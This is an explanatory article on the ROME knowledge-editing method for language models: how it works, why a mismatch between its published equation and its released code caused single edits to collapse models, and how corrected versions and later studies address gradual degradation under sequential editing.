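# Rebuilding ROME: how a mismatch between equation and code made knowledge editing break language models

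## What is ROME, and how did researchers find that one edit could break a model?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for changing one fact in a language model without retraining it. For example, ROME can compute a change to a single matrix of the model's weights so that the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME is a locate-and-edit method, which means it identifies where a model stores a fact and then changes the weights there.

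Such methods are appealing because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. But Meng, Bau and colleagues built ROME to test a hypothesis about where facts sit inside the network (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They warned that it edits only one fact at a time and that they did not intend it for large-scale use. Other researchers soon tried to make many edits to the same model, which remains an open problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares editors over 10,000 successive edits and names the loss of earlier edits and of general abilities as the two main challenges. Early in 2024, however, researchers found that certain single edits with ROME were enough to break the whole model.

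### How ROME changes a fact

A GPT-style model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small two-layer network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP's first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into an intermediate vector, and its second matrix, W, turns that vector into the MLP's output. ROME edits only W, in one layer.

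Meng and colleagues looked for the right layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives that answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state matters for recalling the fact.

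The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points there and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then tried edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and generalization to other wordings peaked at layer 18, the layer ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6.

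The method treats W as a lookup table. The vectors that enter W are keys, and the outputs that W should return for them are values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the corresponding columns of V, then W should satisfy WK ≈ V, so that multiplying W by a key gives approximately its value. An edit adds a new key k_e and its value v_e.

**The key.** k_e has to represent the subject in any context, but the vector at the subject's last token depends on the words before it. ROME therefore puts random texts x_1, …, x_N in front of the prompt p, reads the key at the subject's last token each time, and takes the average:

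k_e = (1/N) Σ k(x_j + p)

Meng and colleagues describe placing 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates, before the prompt. The average of the resulting keys is the *prefixed key*. The key computed from the prompt alone, k(p), is the *unprefixed key*, written k_e^o. The published update does not use the unprefixed key.

**The value.** To find v_e, ROME leaves the weights alone, replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a free vector z, and adjusts z step by step to minimize

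L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here o* is the new object ("Paris"), P_z gives the model's predictions with z in place, and P gives the original model's predictions. The first term is small when the model predicts o* regardless of the prefix. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares P_z and P on a prompt p′ of the form "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location to Paris.

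**The update.** ROME now has to write the pair into W while disturbing the stored associations as little as possible. It looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖, the error over everything already stored, subject to Ŵk_e = v_e. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution. If the old W already minimizes the error, then W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ. The constraint adds a term with a vector of multipliers Λ, so that Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk_eᵀ. Subtracting one from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk_eᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and choosing Λ to satisfy the constraint gives the update matrix Δ = Ŵ − W:

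**Δ = (v_e − W k_e) k_eᵀ C⁻¹ / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)**

- W k_e is the current output for the new key, so v_e − W k_e (a column vector) is the correction that the edit must make.
- C is the covariance of the keys, without subtracting their mean. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for the keys of everything the model has stored. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- k_eᵀ C⁻¹ is a row vector that sets which inputs receive the correction. C⁻¹ plays down directions in which ordinary keys are large, so the edit falls mainly on what is unusual about k_e.
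- k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e is a single number. Dividing by it makes the correction for k_e come out at exactly full size.

A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. For any key k, the edit shifts the output by the correction times (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e). That fraction is 1 when k equals k_e and close to 0 when the two have little in common, so in theory an edit should barely affect unrelated facts.

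### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues also compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Each record includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about related subjects that share the true answer. Three scores compare the probability of the new object with that of the old one after the edit:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable on the edit's own prompt.
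- **Generalization** is the same share on the paraphrases.
- **Locality** (Meng and colleagues call it specificity) is the share of related prompts on which the true object stays more probable. Robert Millikan should remain a physicist after Curie becomes a physician.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality, 3 / (1/E + 1/G + 1/L), so it is low if any one of them is low. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalization but only 10.3% locality, for a combined score of 25.5. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same measures, for a combined 91.5. On GPT-2 XL, its combined score was 89.2. ROME scored well ahead of every other method in the comparison on both models.

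None of the three scores measures whether the edited model can still do other tasks. Meng and colleagues did measure how repetitive its generated text was, but they reported averages over thousands of edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

### Edits that disable the model

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested sequential editing, in which edits accumulate in the same model. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a sample, and applied them one by one to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. As they edited, they measured whether new edits succeeded, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four standard language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection.

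At first the model degraded slowly. Nearly every new edit succeeded, but locality and task performance declined, and some earlier edits were lost. Then the model collapsed abruptly, after as few as about 100 edits in one sample and as many as about 1,000 in another. It lost most of its earlier edits, its scores on the language tasks dropped to zero, and further edits began to fail. When prompted to continue a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show*, a collapsed GPT-J produced "CBS" repeatedly.

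Gupta and colleagues took the facts at which the models had collapsed and made each one the first edit to a fresh model. The fresh model collapsed too, so the cause could not be accumulated drift, in which repeated changes to one layer leave the other layers unable to use its output. They named these *disabling edits*. The average change in the edited layer's weights, normalized for the layer's size, was 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ for a disabling edit and 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ for a normal one, making it about 400 times as large. An efficacy score would not have revealed the problem, because ROME did insert these facts successfully.

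Gupta and colleagues concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". They found no single edit that disabled a model when they used MEMIT, a successor that spreads each change over several layers. They conjectured that ROME was unstable because it concentrated the change in one layer.

A month later Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, measured how common the problem was. They applied each edit in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of the model. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood). They first confirmed that benchmark scores fall as perplexity rises, then counted any edited model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed. Their single-edit experiments,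 which also covered other editing methods and a second dataset, still took about 43 days on one A100 GPU, even with only 50 test sentences.

Their opening example is an edit to GPT-J with the statement "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk". Asked for a story, the edited model produced fragments and a long run of opening brackets. Its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 55.2% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing would give 50%. On HellaSwag, which offers four endings to a passage, it fell from 49.5% to 26.0%, where guessing would give 25%. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, it fell from 61.4% to zero. The statement is true, so an edit does not have to insert a falsehood to break the model.

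ROME caused single-edit collapses in all three models they tested. The last two columns compare the original model with the worst case for each:

| Model | Disabling facts | Share of CounterFact | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 0.35% | 68 → 179,838 | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 50 → 184,391 | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 21 | 0.10% | 37 → 7,751 | 68.1% → 0.1% |

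With 77 disabling facts among the 21,919 tested, a random sequence of edits to GPT-2 XL should reach its first disabling fact after about 285 edits on average. For GPT-J, with 85 disabling facts, the average is about 258. Both figures fall within the range in which Gupta and colleagues saw their models break in the earlier experiment. The rates also help explain why the original evaluation missed the problem. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, which should include about 26 disabling edits, too few to change an average score by even half a point.

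The standard scores can also be wrong for individual edits. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft. The edit received a perfect locality score, but the model's perplexity rose to 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model's general abilities intact.

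In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the disabling facts had a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the" or "Xbox is a product of". The two models also broke on nearly the same facts. Yang and colleagues counted 107 distinct disabling facts across all three models, and their follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), found that the 21 from Llama2-7b harm neither of the other two. That leaves 86 facts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J together, so 76 of the 77 that disabled GPT-2 XL must have disabled GPT-J as well. In the Llama2-7b cases, the subjects instead ended in a period, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

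*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, reproduces the pattern with three examples. Editing the model to place China on the continent of Antarctica raised perplexity 50-fold. Placing Sri Lanka south of Australia did not cause similar damage because the subject, though first in the prompt, is longer than one token. Making Paris the capital of Germany, where the subject is one word but comes late in the prompt, did not cause such damage either.

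The published equation has no special case for short subjects at the start of a prompt, which is a reason to doubt that the limitation was fundamental. Gupta and colleagues had run the default implementation from ROME's inventors, and Yang and colleagues had used a public editing library, EasyEdit, so neither experiment could separate a fault in the method from a fault in the software. In *Rebuilding ROME* (March 2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the disabling edits to the released code, which uses the unprefixed key in some of the places where the equation has k_e.

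## Where does the code depart from the equation, and why does that break some edits?

To identify individual disabling edits, Gupta and colleagues first made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J for *Rebuilding ROME*, each on a fresh copy of the model. They took two measurements after each edit. One was the norm of the update matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), divided by the number of entries. The other was the entropy of the words in ten texts that the edited model generated. Entropy is low when a text repeats the same few words, as a collapsed model's output does.

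Most edits produced small updates, but a second cluster of edits produced much larger ones. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 XL. When Gupta and colleagues made the edits sequentially, every run collapsed at a fact from the second cluster.

The second cluster did not appear with zsRE, a question-answering dataset also used to test editing methods. All the updates were small, and the edited models wrote coherent text. CounterFact differs from zsRE in that its facts are false, its prompts are unfinished sentences rather than questions, and its answers are mostly single tokens. Gupta and colleagues could not tell which difference explained the result.

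The researchers studied the least-squares problem behind ROME at length and found no reason for some updates to be so large. They then examined the code that ROME's inventors had released.

### Two keys in one formula

The published update has the prefixed key k_e in four places. The code has the unprefixed key k_e^o in two of them:

**Δ_imp = (v_e − W k_e^o) k_eᵀ C⁻¹ / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o)**

The mismatch is easy to miss because the code builds the update in two separate functions:

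- `compute_u` produces the row vector. It reads the key at the subject's last token in each of a list of contexts, averages these keys to get k_e, multiplies the average by C⁻¹ and scales the result to length 1.
- `compute_v` produces the column vector. It finds the value v_e, then runs the model once more on the bare prompt alone to get W's current input, k_e^o, and its current output, W k_e^o. It subtracts that output from v_e and divides by the dot product of k_e^o with the vector from `compute_u`.

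Multiplying the two vectors gives Δ_imp. The scaling to length 1 does not change the result, because the scaled vector appears in both the product and the division. Neither function looks wrong on its own. The code prints the dot product during every edit, under the label "Division Factor", so anyone watching a disabling edit could have seen the number that caused the damage.

Gupta and colleagues wrote two repairs, each of which uses a single key throughout. **r-ROME** uses the prefixed key everywhere, which restores the published equation. **p-ROME** uses the unprefixed key everywhere:

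Δ_p = (v_e − W k_e^o) k_e^oᵀ C⁻¹ / (k_e^oᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o)

Comparing the two also tests an assumption in ROME's design, that averaging over random prefixes helps an edit hold in other wordings.

### Why the edit succeeds and the model breaks

Two consequences follow from the implemented formula by algebra. The first concerns the new fact. Multiplying Δ_imp by k_e^o produces k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o in the numerator, which cancels the denominator:

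Δ_imp k_e^o = v_e − W k_e^o, so (W + Δ_imp) k_e^o = v_e

The flawed update therefore stores the value exactly, but at the unprefixed key. Efficacy tests use the prompt without a prefix, so the subject's last token has this same key, which helps explain why disabling edits scored as successes. The later words of the prompt also pass through the damaged matrix, but the test requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one.

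The second consequence concerns everything else the matrix stores. The original W already minimizes the error ‖WK − V‖² over the stored keys and values, so any update Δ raises that error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². Writing r for the correction v_e − W k_e^o, and using C = KKᵀ, the flawed update adds

‖r‖² (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o)²

The smallest possible disturbance from an update that stores the same value at k_e^o is the one p-ROME produces:

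‖r‖² / (k_e^oᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o)

Dividing the first by the second gives

**(k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)(k_e^oᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o)² = 1 / cos²θ**

Here θ is the angle between the two keys, measured using the inner product aᵀC⁻¹b for vectors a and b. If the keys are 10 degrees apart, the flawed update disturbs the stored associations only 3% more than necessary. At 60 degrees it disturbs them 4 times as much as necessary, and at 87 degrees about 365 times. This is why the same coding error can ruin edits to a few facts while being harmless for most.

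Suppose, for example, that C is the identity matrix, k_e = (1, 0), k_e^o = (0.05, 1) and the correction has length 1. The flawed denominator is 0.05, so the flawed update has norm 1/0.05 = 20. With r-ROME the denominator and the norm are both 1, and with p-ROME the norm is about 1. The flawed update's squared disturbance is 400, about 401 times the minimum. For an unrelated stored key such as (0.6, 0.8), the flawed update shifts the output by 12 times the intended correction, while either repair shifts it by less than the correction.

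In this example, each repair largely fails at one of the two keys. r-ROME delivers only 5% of the correction at the unprefixed key, so the model's answer to the bare prompt would hardly change. p-ROME delivers the full correction there but only about 5% at the prefixed key, so the edit would hardly show when other text came first. Using one key throughout keeps the update small, but the edit still has little effect at a very different key.

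The README for Gupta and colleagues' corrected code gives the original implementation's denominator as k_e^oᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o, with the unprefixed key twice, but their paper and the original code both use one key of each kind. This difference matters in the example. With the README's version, the denominator would be about 1, the update would have norm 1, and the bare prompt would receive 5% of the correction. The edit would fail but leave the model intact, so the README's formula cannot explain disabling edits.

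The first context that `compute_u` averages is the bare prompt, which reduces the mismatch only slightly. The usual setting adds 20 generated prefixes, so the unprefixed key makes up 1/21 of k_e. If the unprefixed key were perpendicular to the average of the other 20 keys and equal to it in length, the two keys in the formula would overlap by only 1/21, or about 0.048, and the update would again be about 20 times too large.

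### What the denominators show

The correction, v_e − W k_e^o, cannot be what makes an update huge. `compute_v` learns the value v_e as a shift added to W's output on the bare prompt, and it caps the shift's length at a fixed multiple of that output's length. Subtracting the same output afterwards leaves just the shift, so the correction is capped too, but the code has no similar safeguard for the denominator.

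Yang and colleagues found the mismatch independently and reported it in June 2024, in work they published that November under the title *The Fall of ROME*. They split the update into its numerator, which is a matrix, and its denominator, which is a single number. They then compared the facts that had disabled each model with 1,000 random facts from the rest of CounterFact. The table gives the average norm of the numerator and the average absolute value of the denominator:

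| Model | Numerator, disabling facts | Numerator, other facts | Denominator, disabling facts | Denominator, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 | 79.91 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 140.27 | 88.69 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| Llama2-7b | 4.57 | 16.52 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the numerators of disabling facts were at most about twice as large as those of other facts, but their denominators were roughly 240 times smaller in GPT-2 XL and 320 times smaller in GPT-J. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator suggests updates about 500 times the normal size in both models. This is only a rough estimate, since a ratio of averages is not an average of ratios, but it is close to the 400-fold difference in the January experiments. In Llama2-7b, the numerators of disabling facts were smaller than normal, so the denominators must account for all of the excess update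 size.

These measurements show where the excess arises, but not that the mismatch causes it. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced every unprefixed key in the code with the prefixed one, the same change r-ROME makes. Editing the facts that had disabled each model no longer did so.

### Why so few facts trigger the collapse

The mismatch is present in every edit, but it does serious damage only when the two keys are far apart. This happens when the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt, as it is in nearly all the disabling facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The only exceptions are a few subjects in GPT-J, such as "Jackson Jackson". A token's vector never depends on the tokens after it, so in "France is a part of the" the unprefixed key for "France" is computed without any context. When random text is placed before the prompt, the vector for "France" depends on that text too.

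Yang and colleagues compared the keys using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbors together. In GPT-2 XL, the prefixed and unprefixed keys occupied the same region for ordinary facts but lay apart for disabling facts.

They then plotted the first tokens of ordinary prompts and found the same abnormal distribution. Those facts are safe to edit because the subject's last token comes later in the prompt, so ROME never uses the first token's key. The abnormality therefore comes from the token's position, and the disabling edits are those in which ROME uses the key at that position. This explanation is also consistent with the edit to China doing more harm than the edits to Sri Lanka and Paris.

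A direct measurement also separates first tokens from later ones, which matters because t-SNE maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups. In the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lay an average of 0.578 from their group's center, compared with 13.895 for later tokens, so different words in first position have nearly the same key. The two groups are about equally spread out in the early layers, and the keys of first tokens move closer together only after layer 8. The same happens in GPT-J.

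Yang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what makes the first position special. In the simplest, they put random text in front of the prompts for the disabling facts, and the keys at the subject's last token moved back among the normal ones.

Another test used models that had seemed immune. Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b do not collapse when edited with the facts that disable GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, add a start token before the text, so the subject is never the first token. When the researchers removed the start token and repeated the edits, all three models collapsed too, which shows that the start token had been protecting them. In one such run on Llama2-7b, even the mildest case had a perplexity above 16,000, compared with about 33 for the unedited model.

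They also tested whether the cause was the position embedding, the signal that tells a model where in the text a token stands. In one experiment they gave a subject at the first token the position embedding of the second. In the other they did the reverse, with facts that are normally safe and have their subject at the second token. The table shows the average perplexity after a ROME edit, before and after each swap:

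| Model | First-token subject, given second position | Second-token subject, given first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 → 1,398 | 69 → 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 → 26,978 | 49 → 49 |
| Llama2-7b without start token | 67,437 → 72,693 | 33 → 2,105 |

Position clearly matters in GPT-2 XL, but the first swap did not fully prevent collapse there, since the lowest perplexity was still 1,008. In GPT-J, neither swap made much difference. The position embedding is therefore part of the explanation in some models, but not all of it.

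Yang and colleagues suspected that the deeper cause was that the first token can attend only to itself in every layer, while later tokens can take in information from others. They examined the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to the whole text, and found no significant difference between first tokens and later ones. This fits their explanation, though T5 differs from GPT-style models in other ways that could also matter. The contraction of first-token keys is not necessary for collapse, since it does not appear in Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b or Mistral-7b, all of which collapsed without their start tokens.

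The role of the first token also suggests an answer to the question Gupta and colleagues left open about zsRE. zsRE's prompts are questions, which usually open with a word such as "what" or "who", so the subject would rarely be the first token and the two keys would rarely be far apart. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

First position does not explain the 21 facts that disable Llama2-7b even with its start token in place. The subjects of these facts end in a period. Their denominators are tiny, so the same formula is at fault, and their prefixed and unprefixed keys again lie apart on the map. Yang and colleagues did not establish why a final period has this effect. They decided not to investigate further because the cases were so rare and the same facts did no harm in the other models they tested, including Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b.

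The way the code builds its prefixes may explain the collapses. It puts a period between the random text and the prompt, as in this example from Gupta and colleagues: "Therefore, I like. The President of the USA is". In the bare prompt about "Clint Murchison, Jr.", the period after "Jr" is the first in the text, but in the prefixed copies another period always comes before it. If Llama2-7b represents the first period in a text very differently from later ones, much as GPT-2 XL does with first tokens, the two keys would diverge for exactly these subjects. This would be easy to test, because with prefixes that contain no periods, the keys should agree again and the collapses should stop.

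## How much does the corrected version repair?

Gupta and colleagues compared the original code, r-ROME and p-ROME on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts, using GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They first made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then made all 5,000 in a row on a single copy. During the sequential runs, they tracked general ability with four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark: sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

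### Single edits

With r-ROME, the updates to GPT-J were orders of magnitude smaller than the outsized ones that the original code had produced. The editing scores changed much less:

| Model | Code | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Original | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| GPT-J | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| GPT-J | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
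| GPT-2 XL | Original | 99.94 | 96.38 | 75.80 | 89.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | r-ROME | 98.98 | 95.75 | 76.39 | 89.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | p-ROME | 99.68 | 88.67 | 76.28 | 87.15 |

The combined score improved only on GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL, r-ROME did slightly worse than the original code, and p-ROME lost more than two points.

Even the gain on GPT-J is uncertain. Facts whose edits disable the model cannot explain it, because a sample of 5,000 should contain only about 19 of them, too few to move an average by more than 0.4 points. The original code also scored differently when Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J in 2022, with 99.1 on generalization, 78.9 on locality and 91.5 overall. Those scores are closer to the r-ROME row than to the original row here, and against them r-ROME's advantage would be 0.7 points. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss why the two sets of scores for the original code differ.

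Of the two repairs, r-ROME scored higher on generalization than p-ROME, by 2 points on GPT-J and 7 on GPT-2 XL, so averaging the key over random prefixes seems to help an edit hold when the prompt is reworded.

### 5,000 edits in a row

The sequential test on GPT-J shows a much larger benefit:

| Code | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
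| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The model's GLUE scores collapsed almost immediately with the original code. With r-ROME, the updates grew smoothly and no single edit broke the model, which is good evidence that the coding error caused the sudden collapses.

Each score depends only on which of two objects the model gives the higher probability. A model with no preference between them would score about 50 on all three measures, so the original code's 57.53 indicates a broken model rather than one that half works.

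r-ROME's locality also looks worse against the same floor. It fell from 80.62 after single edits to 59.52 after 5,000 sequential ones, losing about two-thirds of its lead over chance. On prompts about related subjects, the true object was on average 26 percentage points more probable than the false one after single edits, but only 0.16 points more probable after the sequential run. p-ROME's locality of 52.57 is barely different from the collapsed model's.

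Gupta and colleagues' results support the claim that r-ROME got through 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues go further and write that it enables large-scale sequential editing "without loss of performance", which their limitations section contradicts. There they acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines at scale and that the updates keep growing, which they call an inherent limitation of ROME.

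Neither repair was clearly better on GLUE. Late in the GPT-J run, p-ROME preserved general ability better than r-ROME, but on GPT-2 XL it did worse. Gupta and colleagues suspect that random prefixes add noise and that p-ROME's weaker generalization affects the smaller model more, but they did not test either explanation.

### The facts that used to break the model

Averages over 5,000 facts are a poor measure of how the repair handles the few facts whose edits had disabled the models. Yang and colleagues tested those facts separately with C-ROME, which is the same repair as r-ROME and had stopped the collapses. In GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity after an edit was 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. In GPT-J it was 51.8, compared with 49.0, and in Llama2-7b it did not measurably change.

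However, most of the edits no longer worked:

| Model | Efficacy, bare prompt | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalization, bare prompt | Generalization, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.19% | 100% | 14.29% | 16.88% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% | 30.77% | 32.94% |
| Llama2-7b | 18.65% | 91.27% | 12.70% | 29.37% |

The cause is that r-ROME guarantees the new value only at the prefixed key. For the bare prompt, the edited matrix returns

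(W + Δ) k_e^o = W k_e^o + s (v_e − W k_e), where s = (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

The number s is the share of the correction that reaches the bare prompt. Its numerator is the overlap between a fact's two keys, which was the denominator in the original code. That overlap averaged 0.04 for disabling facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and about 10 for ordinary facts, whose two keys nearly agree. If the prefixed keys of disabling facts are of ordinary size, s is about 0.004 for those facts, so the bare prompt receives about 0.4% of the correction. The small overlap that made the original update explode now makes the edit too weak to register. Individual facts vary around the average, which may be why 26 of the 85 edits to GPT-J still held.

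Yang and colleagues' remedy is to test the edited model with random text in front of any prompt whose first token would otherwise be the subject. They draw this text from the prefixes used during the edit. The subject's key then lies close to the prefixed key, and the model retrieves the new value.

Generalization remained low. It was below that of ordinary facts, which reached 42% to 50% in the same tests. (These percentages are not comparable with Gupta and colleagues' scores, because Yang and colleagues used a different scoring procedure.)

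The corrected code is a real improvement, though whether it counts as a repair depends on which problem needed fixing. The original code destroyed the model while the edit appeared to succeed. The corrected code leaves the model intact, and an ordinary efficacy test detects its failures, so a user can discard the edit or try another method.

Adding a prefix at test time is less convincing as a fix for the edit itself. Users have to know which prompts need a prefix, and the test used prefixes that had already been used to compute the key, so it was about as easy as such a test can be.

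p-ROME does not offer an obvious way out either. It would store the new value at the bare key, but in GPT-2 XL different words in first position have nearly the same key. An edit to "France" in that position would therefore probably affect other first words too. Gupta and colleagues did not report p-ROME's results on the disabling facts separately.

The failed edits are a minor problem in practice, because they involve less than 0.4% of CounterFact and the start token prevents the first-token problem in many newer models. The loss of locality over thousands of edits is more serious, because it affects ordinary facts.

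### Why models still degrade gradually

In January 2024, Gupta and colleagues saw both abrupt collapse and a slower decline. r-ROME removes the known cause of the abrupt collapses, but each edit still adds a matrix to the same weights, so the changes accumulate.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME and three other editors, including MEMIT. The norm of the edited weights rose with every method, although adding one matrix to another can also reduce the norm. Ordinary fine-tuning increases norms too, but it enlarges all the matrices together, while editing enlarges one or a few and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

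To see how editing affects the rest of the network, researchers ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL before and after editing it with ROME. The hidden states kept their size up to the edited layer, but after 2,000 edits those at layer 40 had shrunk to almost half their original size.

They also trained simple classifiers on the unedited model to tell which of two layers a hidden state came from. The classifiers were almost perfect before editing, but afterward they began to confuse the layers that follow the edited one. Later layers were therefore receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on.

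**Why the norm keeps growing.** Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the growth to a feedback loop. They analyze the same update as ROME's published equation, simplified by setting C to the identity matrix. If edit n stores value v_n at key k_n, then

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_n‖² − ‖W_{n−1} k_n‖²) / ‖k_n‖²

The edit replaces the matrix W's output for k_n and leaves its output for inputs perpendicular to k_n unchanged. The norm of W therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old output. The new value is usually longer because the editor finds it by adding a learned shift to the old output. A larger W produces longer outputs, which lead to longer new values, which enlarge W further.

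ROME's cap on the shift would not stop this, because the cap is a multiple of the current output's length and rises with it. In experiments with MEMIT on Llama3-8B and GPT-J, the norm grew roughly exponentially.

**Rising condition number.** A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on how far a stored key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value. This limit increases with the condition number.

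They then edited Llama2-7b with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains a separate network to produce weight changes. The condition number rose with all three because the largest singular value kept increasing while the smallest hardly changed. With ROME, the largest singular value of the accumulated update rose from 7.25 after 10 edits to 57.61 after 200.

The key mismatch probably doesn't explain this, since 200 random edits to Llama2-7b should include only about 0.2 disabling facts. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a high condition number allows heavy damage without proving that it occurred.

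*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model is especially harmed by damage to the strongest directions in its weight matrices, those with the largest singular values. Zhang and colleagues split weight matrices of Llama3-8B into rank-one pieces, each with its own singular value. Keeping only the pieces with the largest values, which made up 5% of the total of the singular values, preserved 62.6% of the model's performance on GLUE tasks. Random changes of equal size also did far more harm when they affected the strongest directions than when they affected weak ones.

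Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in batches of 100. General ability held for about the first 1,000 edits but had almost entirely collapsed by the end. By then, the dominant directions they tracked were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

In a longer test on GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one edited matrix from 105.51 to 20,946.66, nearly 200 times its original value. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose only about sixfold, so the growth was concentrated in a small part of the matrix.

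Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix called REVIVE, which removes from each update any component that involves the strongest directions. With REVIVE, the norm ended at 163.47. After 10,000 edits by editors using REVIVE, Llama3-8B kept an average of 86% of its original GLUE performance. Because protecting these directions prevented most of the decline, changes to them are probably part of the cause rather than just a symptom. They did not test ROME, however.

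### How far sequential editing gets now

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares editors by how they treat earlier edits. It proves an upper bound on the norm of the edited weights after t edits, assuming that keys and corrections stay below a fixed size:

| Treatment of earlier edits | Added norm, at most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Proportional to t | Every update can be equally large |
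| Protect their keys as well as the original ones | Proportional to 1 + log t | Edit t can add at most a multiple of 1/t |
| Match the result of making all edits jointly | Constant | The total correction and the protection grow at the same rate |

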